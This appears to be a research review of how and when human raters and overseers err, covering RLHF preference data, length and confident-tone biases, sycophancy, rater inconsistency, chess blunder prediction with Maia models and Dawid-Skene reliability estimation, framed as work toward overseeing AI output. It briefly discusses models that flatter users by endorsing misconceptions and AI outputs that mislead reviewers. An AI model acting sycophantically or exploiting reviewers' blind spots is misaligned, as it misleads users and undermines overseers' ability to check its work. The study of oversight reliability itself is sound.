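The easiest check on a rater's judgment is to compare it with other raters' judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Not counting pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

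The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely reasons. One pair could have several.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. Raters who disagree about which answer is better are not necessarily mistaken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect personal taste rather than error.

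That conclusion fits their samples, but it doesn't mean that raters rarely err. In up to a quarter of the disagreements, an answer contained a mistake that some raters may have missed. The method also can't find errors that all the raters share.

Even in the disagreement over necklaces, some raters may have made an error, depending on which of Coyne's three roles they have. If the designers want short answers and hired raters to apply that standard, anyone who chose the 356-word answer was wrong.

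Coyne finds that well-known projects gave raters different roles. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic collected its HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset by letting crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit, and didn't filter them by agreement. A label that counted as a mistake at OpenAI could therefore have been acceptable at Anthropic. Coyne adds that many instructions don't specify whose standard applies, so raters on the same project may be judging by different standards.

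### Labels that reward models reject

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in the HH dataset using reward models as the standard. They took eight models that scored highly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and counted how many gave the higher score to the answer the rater had chosen.

| Reward models that supported the rater's choice | Share of labels |
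|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

About 26% of labels had the support of three models or fewer. The figure was 39% for harmlessness labels and 21% for helpfulness labels.

To find out why, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three people rate them again and explain their choices. Of the labels that all eight models and the new raters rejected, 64% were simple labelling mistakes. One label that no model supported came from a conversation about what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer suggested a bed and toys. The original rater preferred the other, which suggested asking the dog.

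The 64% comes from a small and unusual sample. At most 40 labels could qualify, and the published percentages fit 21 out of 33. Even if 64% of all labels without any support were mislabelled, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The other groups must contain some mistakes too, but the 26% is not an error rate.

Reward models are also a weak standard. These eight disagreed with each other on 56% of the pairs in the dataset. Even a strong preference doesn't prove that one answer is better, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

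Reward models learn from human comparisons, so they can pick up the raters' errors. If raters and models both favour longer answers, checking labels against the models will not expose one chosen for length. Peters and colleagues described the same problem in models that check annotators' work. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly documented length bias in reward models. It tests for this bias with school mathematics questions, because a writer can pad the answers without changing whether they are correct. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their eight models may not match true human preferences.

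In some of the disputed pairs, neither answer was better. In the harmlessness data, the new raters often judged both answers bad, for example because both gave usable advice on cheating in an exam. The original raters and the reward models still had to rank one above the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option.

Two results support their approach. The more reward models supported a label, the more often the new raters agreed with it. Yeh and colleagues also reversed the labels that no model supported, removed pairs likely to contain two bad answers, and trained a language model on the revised data. That model beat or tied with one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts.

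However, another AI model, GPT-4o, judged that contest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges, found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers more than human annotators did, by 11.3 percentage points. When the annotators called a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The cleaned labels may be more accurate or just closer to what AI models prefer.

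### Longer answers

Length is the best-known influence on raters. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated how often the preferred answer was the longer one. In WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures were higher in two other datasets (59.6% and 63.1%), but one used upvotes on technical forums and the other used preferences generated by a model.

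Recent measurements of how much raters favor longer answers vary widely. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But in *PRIMEAPE*, people judging which of two Hindi answers was more relevant preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. A developer can't assume that a length effect measured on one dataset will hold on another.

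The longer answer is often the better one. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at known levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Raters chose the better output 66.9% of the time, so they would have done far better by always picking the longer one. The researchers then reversed which output was longer and asked returning raters to judge again, but concluded that even this could not fully separate length from quality, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis.

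Removing the influence of answer length can make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment with two ways of making the models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

There is stronger evidence that a rater's preference is an error when an independent standard contradicts it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the qualities that matter for safety. This doesn't prove that length caused the bad choices, since raters may have preferred the longer answers for other reasons.

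*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them. It also found that an average rating needs three or four raters to be moderately reliable, meaning that a second panel would give similar ratings, though both panels could be wrong.

Raters also differ in how much detail they want, which was the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. The average preference for longer answers can therefore be small even when individual raters have strong preferences in opposite directions. A rater's past choices between long and short answers will probably predict their next choice better than any general rule.

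### Confident answers

The evidence that raters make mistakes is clearest for answers with a confident tone, because Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves and compared the errors they found with those crowdworkers marked. The table shows how often each group found a factual error in answers written in three styles.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
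|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones.

The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between the 12.5% and 24.6% they found could be partly due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither explains why crowdworkers missed nearly all the errors in the assertive answers.

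Crowdworkers had instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but they may not have taken the time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, which suggests a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones. The difference was not significant, although Hosking and colleagues had expected people to trust complex language more. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both kinds of answer.

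Tone may also affect overall ratings. A separate group scored answers for quality from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other people found the answers. The correlation doesn't show which one caused the other. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while a factual error lowered it much less.

Raters' first impressions of an answer seem to affect their other judgements of it. As an attention check, some crowdworkers saw an answer that belonged to a different question. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though its facts didn't depend on the question. Instructions can change what raters notice. When people checked for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely.

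### Answers that agree with the user

AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters reward this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the HH dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features.

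The model correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on answer pairs held out of its training data, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

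These results predict which answers raters choose, but not when those choices are wrong. A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user has made no mistake if the user is right.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was false. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the language model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The test was demanding because the researchers used a preference model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 endorsements for each misconception.

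The crowdworkers in this experiment hadn't stated the misconception themselves, so they had no reason to enjoy being agreed with. More likely, they didn't know the answer and found a false argument convincing. More knowledgeable raters might do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer endorsing the misconception above the one fully correcting it 45% of the time. This is another reason not to treat a reward model's scores as ground truth.

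In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets. They used an AI model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The model matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time on a test set of 299 examples.

The gap is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. A positive gap means that raters tended to choose the more agreeable answer.

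| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH, raters leaned towards agreement much less when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim than when the user made a valid factual one. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions, they leaned towards agreement even more. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse invalid claims.

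Raising the stakes also had different effects in the two datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A predictor fitted to one dataset could therefore get the direction of this effect wrong on another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' different roles help explain the contrast, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers. In addition, an AI model decided which moral claims were "invalid", and some raters might reasonably dispute its judgments.

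Raters' overall preference for agreeable answers is too weak to predict individual choices well. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters in HH and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59% of the time, and raters in Community Alignment about 52%.

### Formatting

There is less evidence on formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's website for comparing chatbots, lists emojis, formatting and a conversational style among the cues that may sway voters. It adds that some voters may not read both answers carefully, and that people may favour a model that responds faster. These are warnings about possible biases, not measurements.

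In Zhang and colleagues' samples, raters often disagree about layout, which suggests differences in taste more than a shared error. To test whether formatting causes errors, researchers would need to give raters the same correct and incorrect answers in several layouts and see whether the layout affects how often they choose the incorrect ones.

### Raters who contradict themselves

When gold labels are missing, researchers can also check raters against their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings three separate times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, an annotator gave 100 to one request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with nearly the same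 meaning.

When people scored three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. In those cases, at least one score must be a poor guide to the person's view, but the comparison can't show which.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore raises the average harm rating, and it also flips 18.6% of majority verdicts.

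Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient. The scale could produce part of the pattern. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone who scores near the middle has room to vary in both directions. Severe raters would then look more consistent even if they were no more careful.

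There are no gold labels, so the flipped verdicts may not be corrections. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Later work on estimating raters' reliability offers ways to give doubtful labels less weight instead of discarding them.

In the same study, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in how consistent raters were. A developer who wants to know how consistent a rater is will probably have to show them some items twice.

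### Raters under strain

A rater may also judge answers differently after hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to test for this, but they have no data from raters. They draw on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, whose working conditions resemble those of some raters.

In their model, if a share f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average probability changes by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the average probability of choosing it rises by 3 points. If the answers were otherwise evenly matched, raters would choose the comforting one 53% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward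 model would score it about 0.12 higher.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove that shift. If the raters' judgements are correlated, it would also add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

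The most direct of the five predictions is that raters will increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers the longer they are exposed to distressing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which AI companies and their contractors don't normally publish. Outsiders could test whether finished models are especially validating in conversations about distress, but a company might have deliberately designed its model that way. If raters' preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

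### What triggers each error, and whether skill helps

None of these studies compares skilled and unskilled raters on the same preference data under the same conditions, so the evidence in the last column is mostly indirect.

| Error | Direction | Observable trigger | Evidence that skill alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | Towards the clearly worse answer | All eight reward models oppose the label | None; careful re-rating exposed the mistakes, but the study did not compare skill levels |
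| Length | Usually towards the longer answer, which may be better | Difference in length; reading instead of listening | None; individual tastes vary widely |
| Confident tone | Towards overlooking factual errors | Assertive wording | Indirect; researchers found far more errors than crowdworkers, but also checked more carefully |
| Agreement with the user | Towards endorsing a false or unsupported claim in some datasets, away from it in others | User states a view; the misconception is plausible | Indirect; non-experts did worse on harder misconceptions |
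| Formatting | Not established | Lists, headings and emojis | None |
| Inconsistent harm ratings | Towards lower harm scores, perhaps partly because of the scale | Different scores for repeated or reworded items | No skill comparison; personal traits predicted almost nothing |
| Strain (hypothesis only) | Towards comforting, validating answers | Long exposure to distressing content | None |

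## Predicting individual mistakes in chess

Chess should be one of the easiest places to predict individual human errors, because it offers the gold labels and skill comparisons that the studies of raters mostly lacked. Websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games move by move, along with each player's rating and often the time left on the clock. For positions with six or fewer pieces, computers have worked out exactly which moves are mistakes.

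### An exact definition of a mistake

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used those positions to find which features of a decision best predict that a person will get it wrong. They identified mistakes with a tablebase, which lists the result of every position with up to six pieces if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates. The researchers did not use chess engines because, although engines play far better than any human, their evaluations are only estimates. An engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the second move a mistake.

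By this standard, a blunder is a move that worsens the result the player could have forced, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. Anderson and colleagues excluded positions that were already lost, where no move can make things worse. The remaining data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by some of the world's best players in international tournaments. To keep the time limits comparable, they focused on amateur games that gave each player three minutes for the whole game.

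The possible predictors of a chess mistake fall into three groups: the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. These correspond to the overseer, the conditions and the item in the general error model.

### Blunder potential

If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is:

β = b / n

This is the probability that someone who picked a legal move at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, so Anderson and colleagues tried a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then:

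P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the grandmasters. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, 10 of them blunders, so that β is 0.5. For an amateur, each sound move has a weight of 15 and each blunder a weight of 1, so the chance of a blunder is 10 / (150 + 10), or 6.3%. For a grandmaster it is 10 / (1,000 + 10), or 1.0%.

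| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Grandmasters (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula matches the general shape of the observed rates but does not fit them exactly. It implies that a grandmaster in a very dangerous position is more likely to blunder than an amateur in a fairly safe one. This held in the records, where players rated 2700 blundered more often at a β of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

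Among the amateurs, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player nearly always wins the game. The blunder rate also rose sharply when players had only a few seconds left, but it changed little once they had more than about ten seconds.

Players blundered more often on the moves they spent longest on, even when Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in the same position. This is probably because people take longer when they don't know what to do, not because thinking longer causes blunders. A slow decision is therefore a warning sign, and a manager who assumes that a slow review was a careful one could be trusting reviews that are more likely to be wrong.

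Blunder potential counts the bad moves but ignores how hard each one is to recognise. Salant and Spenkuch (2026), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied this difficulty using data on hundreds of millions of moves. They treated a winning or losing move as more complex when it takes more turns to force the end of the game. According to NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess*, players were less likely to choose a winning move, and more likely to choose a losing one, when the move was complex. Salant and Spenkuch conclude that players satisfice, meaning they settle for a move that seems good enough instead of comparing all the moves and choosing the best.

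### How well difficulty, skill and time predict a blunder

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether a single decision would be a blunder. They trained decision trees on different sets of features, using 600,000 amateur decisions. Half of these were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
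| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

The extra measures of difficulty counted the opponent's good and bad replies to each move. A blunder is harder to notice if the opponent would probably fail to punish it. Results for the grandmasters were similar, at 77%, and again depended entirely on difficulty.

The 55% figure is consistent with ratings being good predictors of who will win a game, because a game consists of dozens of moves and a small advantage on each adds up to a large advantage in the result. Likewise, a reviewer's long-term record could be a good guide to the quality of a year's work without being much help in predicting any one verdict.

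Real games contain far fewer blunders than this test did. Judging by the counts, about 4.5% of the decisions in the original data were blunders, so 75% accuracy on the test doesn't mean that three quarters of the moves flagged in ordinary play would be mistakes.

Anderson and colleagues also ran the task as an online quiz, in which 720 visitors to chess forums saw pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and chose the one where White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time and the model 79%. The AUC essentially measures how often the wrong decision is picked out of such a pair, so the model's 79% is roughly comparable to the 0.65 to 0.75 that Peters and colleagues achieved with search annotators. The comparison with the forum visitors is less even, because the model's main feature came from a tablebase, while the visitors had to judge the danger for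 themselves.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

Difficulty predicts so much partly because some positions are far more dangerous than others. To remove that variation, Anderson and colleagues took 25 positions in which amateurs had blundered more than 500 times each and made separate predictions for each position. Predictions were 62% accurate using the player's rating alone, 54% using time alone, and 63% using both. Choosing which of several reviewers should check a patch is the same kind of problem, because the patch is the same whoever reviews it. Skill may therefore be more useful for assigning work than the earlier 55% suggests.

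Among the most common positions, Anderson and colleagues found several in which rating made almost no difference to the blunder rate and several in which stronger players blundered more often. They call the latter skill-anomalous. Deliberate sacrifice can't explain their examples. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win had no long-term benefit.

Anderson and colleagues did not identify why stronger players err more often in these positions. One possible cause is a familiar pattern that misleads only the people who know it, like the smothered mate in Bilalić and colleagues' experiments. An error model that assumes risk always falls with skill will rank players' risk in the wrong order here. Finding these positions took thousands of decisions on the same position by players of known strength. Datasets such as MultiPref, with four raters per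 pair of answers, have far too few judgments per pair to reveal equivalent cases.

### Why a weakened engine is a poor imitation of a weak player

Another way to predict a mistake is to predict the move. An obvious method is to weaken an engine until it wins and loses about as often as a human of a certain rating, then see where it makes mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested this method on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They sorted games into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900 and counted how often each program chose the same move as the human. They ignored the first few moves of each game, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

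Researchers weakened Stockfish, a leading engine, by limiting how many moves ahead it could search. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was generally the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also created weaker opponents from Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, by using versions saved at different stages of its training. The strongest version matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version matched the moves of players at one skill level much better than those of players at another. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

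A likely reason is that engines and people are weak in different ways. An engine with a short search overlooks very little within its search limit but misses whatever lies beyond it. A human beginner may know a long sequence of opening moves and then leave a queen where the opponent can take it. Two players can therefore lose equally often while making different mistakes. Similarly, a developer can't assume that a less capable AI model will miss the same faults as a human reviewer, even if the two have the same error rate.

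### Learning from human games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a network similar to Leela's to predict the next move a human would play instead of the move that would win. They called it Maia and made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Each version tested did best on players in or near its own band, matching between 50.8% and 52.9% of their moves. The version trained on players rated 1900 matched only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100.

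Letting Maia search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, reduced its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it the previous 12 moves (six by each player) raised accuracy by about 3 points. A human's next move evidently depends on more than the current position, perhaps because people stick to plans.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict blunders. They couldn't use a tablebase because they wanted to cover whole games, so they counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, based on Stockfish's evaluation. These labels are less certain than those of Anderson and colleagues, but they apply to any position.

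On test data in which half the moves were blunders, the network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% of the time when it was also given the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's score for the position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not report how much each addition contributed, so some of the gain may have come from Stockfish's score, which a human player would not have had. The scale of the training also mattered. The network was trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The best of the simpler methods, trained on far less data, was right 56.4% of the time from the board alone.

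Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the researchers' best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of the players who faced them had blundered. The researchers suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise. The comparison isn't exact, because common positions come mostly from the beginning or end of a game.

### Maia's successors

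The nine versions of Maia learned separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. One version might predict that players rated 1300 would find the right move, and the next that players rated 1400 would miss it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The network matched 53.3% of players' moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best single version of Maia.

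The new model was also more consistent. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with about 1% for Maia. Tang and colleagues chose not to force this pattern on every position, because players at different levels may have real differences that don't follow it, as in skill-anomalous positions.

Later models raised accuracy further. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Maia-3, reports the figures below, all for the same 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess.

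| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| ALLIE | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced ALLIE, which reads a game as a sequence of moves. GPT-3.5 is a general language model and, as the paper points out, was never intended to play chess. Maia-3 sees the current position and the seven before it, and Monroe and colleagues found that this history helped substantially. On the *Maia-2* software page, CSSLab now recommends Maia-3 for new projects.

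*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) measured the effects of history and time pressure separately. A version of the model that saw only the board and the ratings matched 47.6% of players' moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding clock information raised it to 55.2%. But the first version scored well below Maia-2's published result, so some of the improvement may have made up for a weak starting point.

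The clock helped Otter predict moves, though it did not improve Anderson and colleagues' predictions of blunders. Both results can be true, because a player short of time may switch from one sound move to another.

These scores are unlikely to approach 100% because, as Tang and colleagues note, even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure, which counts exact matches, for ignoring this natural variation.

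A model can also match human moves well overall and still predict mistakes poorly. Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, which Kumar S describes as a known limitation of all earlier human chess models. This can happen when a model predicts only the most likely move. Suppose 60% of players in some position choose the one sound move, and the other 40% divide equally among four different blunders. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will always predict the sound move in that position, and never a blunder.

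Adding up the model's probabilities for the four blunders still gives the correct risk of 40%, but this requires knowing which moves are blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried using their move predictors to predict blunders and found that networks trained specifically for that task did far better.

Other research models individual people. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduced Maia4All, which can adapt to a player's style from as few as 20 games. It first needs long records from other players, about 2,500 games each according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. The method also worked on individual writing styles. A company with a few long-serving reviewers might use a similar method to model a new reviewer, although imitating someone's style is easier than predicting their rare mistakes.

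### What Maia-2 retains when it plays badly

When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, its internal calculations may lack the information needed to find the right move, or may contain that information without using it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chose a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. They then changed only the rating, keeping the position and the network fixed.

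The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 facts about the board from the network's internal activity, such as whether a certain piece was under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy typically varied by about 0.6 percentage points between rating settings. They could recover the facts equally easily whether Maia-2 chose a good move or a bad one.

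Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer, which converts internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 facts. At ratings below 1200, the share of test positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activity at the highest rating setting. The rest of the network was unchanged, so it must already have contained the information needed for the better moves.

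This supports the second explanation for the facts that Jiao and colleagues measured. However, all 172 facts concern the current board, and weak players may fail because they can't plan several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues earlier found that an engine's overall evaluation of a position was easier to recover from Maia-2 at higher rating settings, while simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, were equally easy to recover at every setting. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that retraining the last layer doesn't show where in the network the adjustment for skill normally happens.

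The experiment studied a model of chess players, and real players may differ from it. A beginner who leaves a knight undefended may not have noticed the threat, even though a probe can find that threat in Maia-2. Such a model can correctly predict a person's mistake for the wrong reason. The reason may matter only when conditions change. For example, if a manager gives reviewers a tool that highlights threats, whether it helps depends on why they make mistakes, and a model that has only learned to copy their choices may predict the wrong effect.

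### What doesn't carry over to oversight

Calculating β, the best predictor in Anderson and colleagues' study, requires a tablebase to identify every blunder in the position. Anyone with an equivalent list for an AI system's output would already know which verdicts were wrong and would not need to predict them. Nobody has such a list if the AI knows more than its overseers, as in AISI's version of the problem.

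Even with the list, β would often be useless. A reviewer who must approve or reject an output has two options, one of them wrong, so β is 0.5 for every item. The same is true of a rater choosing the better of two answers. When Anderson and colleagues compared only positions with the same number of moves and blunders, other measures of difficulty still gave about 70% accuracy. But those measures counted the opponent's good and bad replies, and they also came from the tablebase.

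Open-ended review presents the opposite difficulty. A person asked to find problems in a research report or a large code change can raise any objection, including one that nobody anticipated, so there is no fixed list of possible responses and no total to divide by.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues' board-only network is a better template for oversight, because it predicts mistakes without being given the right answer. It learned which positions tend to produce blunders, and a similar network might learn which kinds of AI output tend to mislead reviewers. Training it still required correct labels, which came from an engine that plays far better than the people whose moves it labeled. For the hardest AI output, the AI under review may be the only system that much better than the reviewers.

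A lack of data is another obstacle. Peters and colleagues had fewer than one annotation task for every 4,000 blunders in the chess training set. The rules of chess also don't change, so games from ten years ago are still useful for predicting mistakes today, whereas developers often replace their AI models, which may make older data on overseers' mistakes less useful.

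## Estimating each rater's reliability from labels

Chess researchers could check moves against a tablebase or a strong engine. Developers who collect preferences usually have no comparable answer key, but many have labels from several raters on the same items. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used patterns of agreement in such labels to estimate the raters' error rates and the right answers together. The simplest models let error rates differ only between raters, while later ones also let them differ between items.

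### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each possible label. A table might show that a rater picks answer A 95% of the time when A is better, but picks B only 70% of the time when B is better. A single accuracy figure would not show that the rater leans towards A.

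Nobody knows the true answers at the start, so the procedure begins with a guess, such as the majority votes, and then alternates between two steps. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data.

One step estimates the true answer to each item from the current tables. For each possible answer, it multiplies the answer's overall frequency by the probability of each rater's label if that answer were true, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better and, according to the current tables, rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time. Rater 1 picks A and the other two pick B. The equal frequencies cancel out, so the product for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that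 A is better is 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, so the more reliable rater outweighs the other two.

The other step re-estimates the tables, weighting each item by those probabilities. If the probabilities that A is better add up to 50 across all the items a rater judged, and to 45 across the items where the rater picked A, the rater's new rate of picking A when A is better is 45/50, or 90%. The new tables give new probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the figures settle. No cycle makes the recorded labels less probable, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

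The multiplication assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, and the method assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on easy and hard items. Huang and colleagues argue that joint estimation avoids penalising raters who happened to get ambiguous comparisons, but the model has no term for difficulty. When raters split evenly on an item, each is credited with about half a correct answer, which lowers the score of anyone who sees many such items.

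### Adding difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the person from the question:

P(right) = σ(skill − difficulty)

A rater with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of being right on an item of difficulty 0, 50% on difficulty 1, and 12% on difficulty 3. Unlike examiners, who have an answer key, developers may have to estimate the answers as well. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces models that estimate rater competence and item difficulty together to work by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009 and Raykar and colleagues in 2010.

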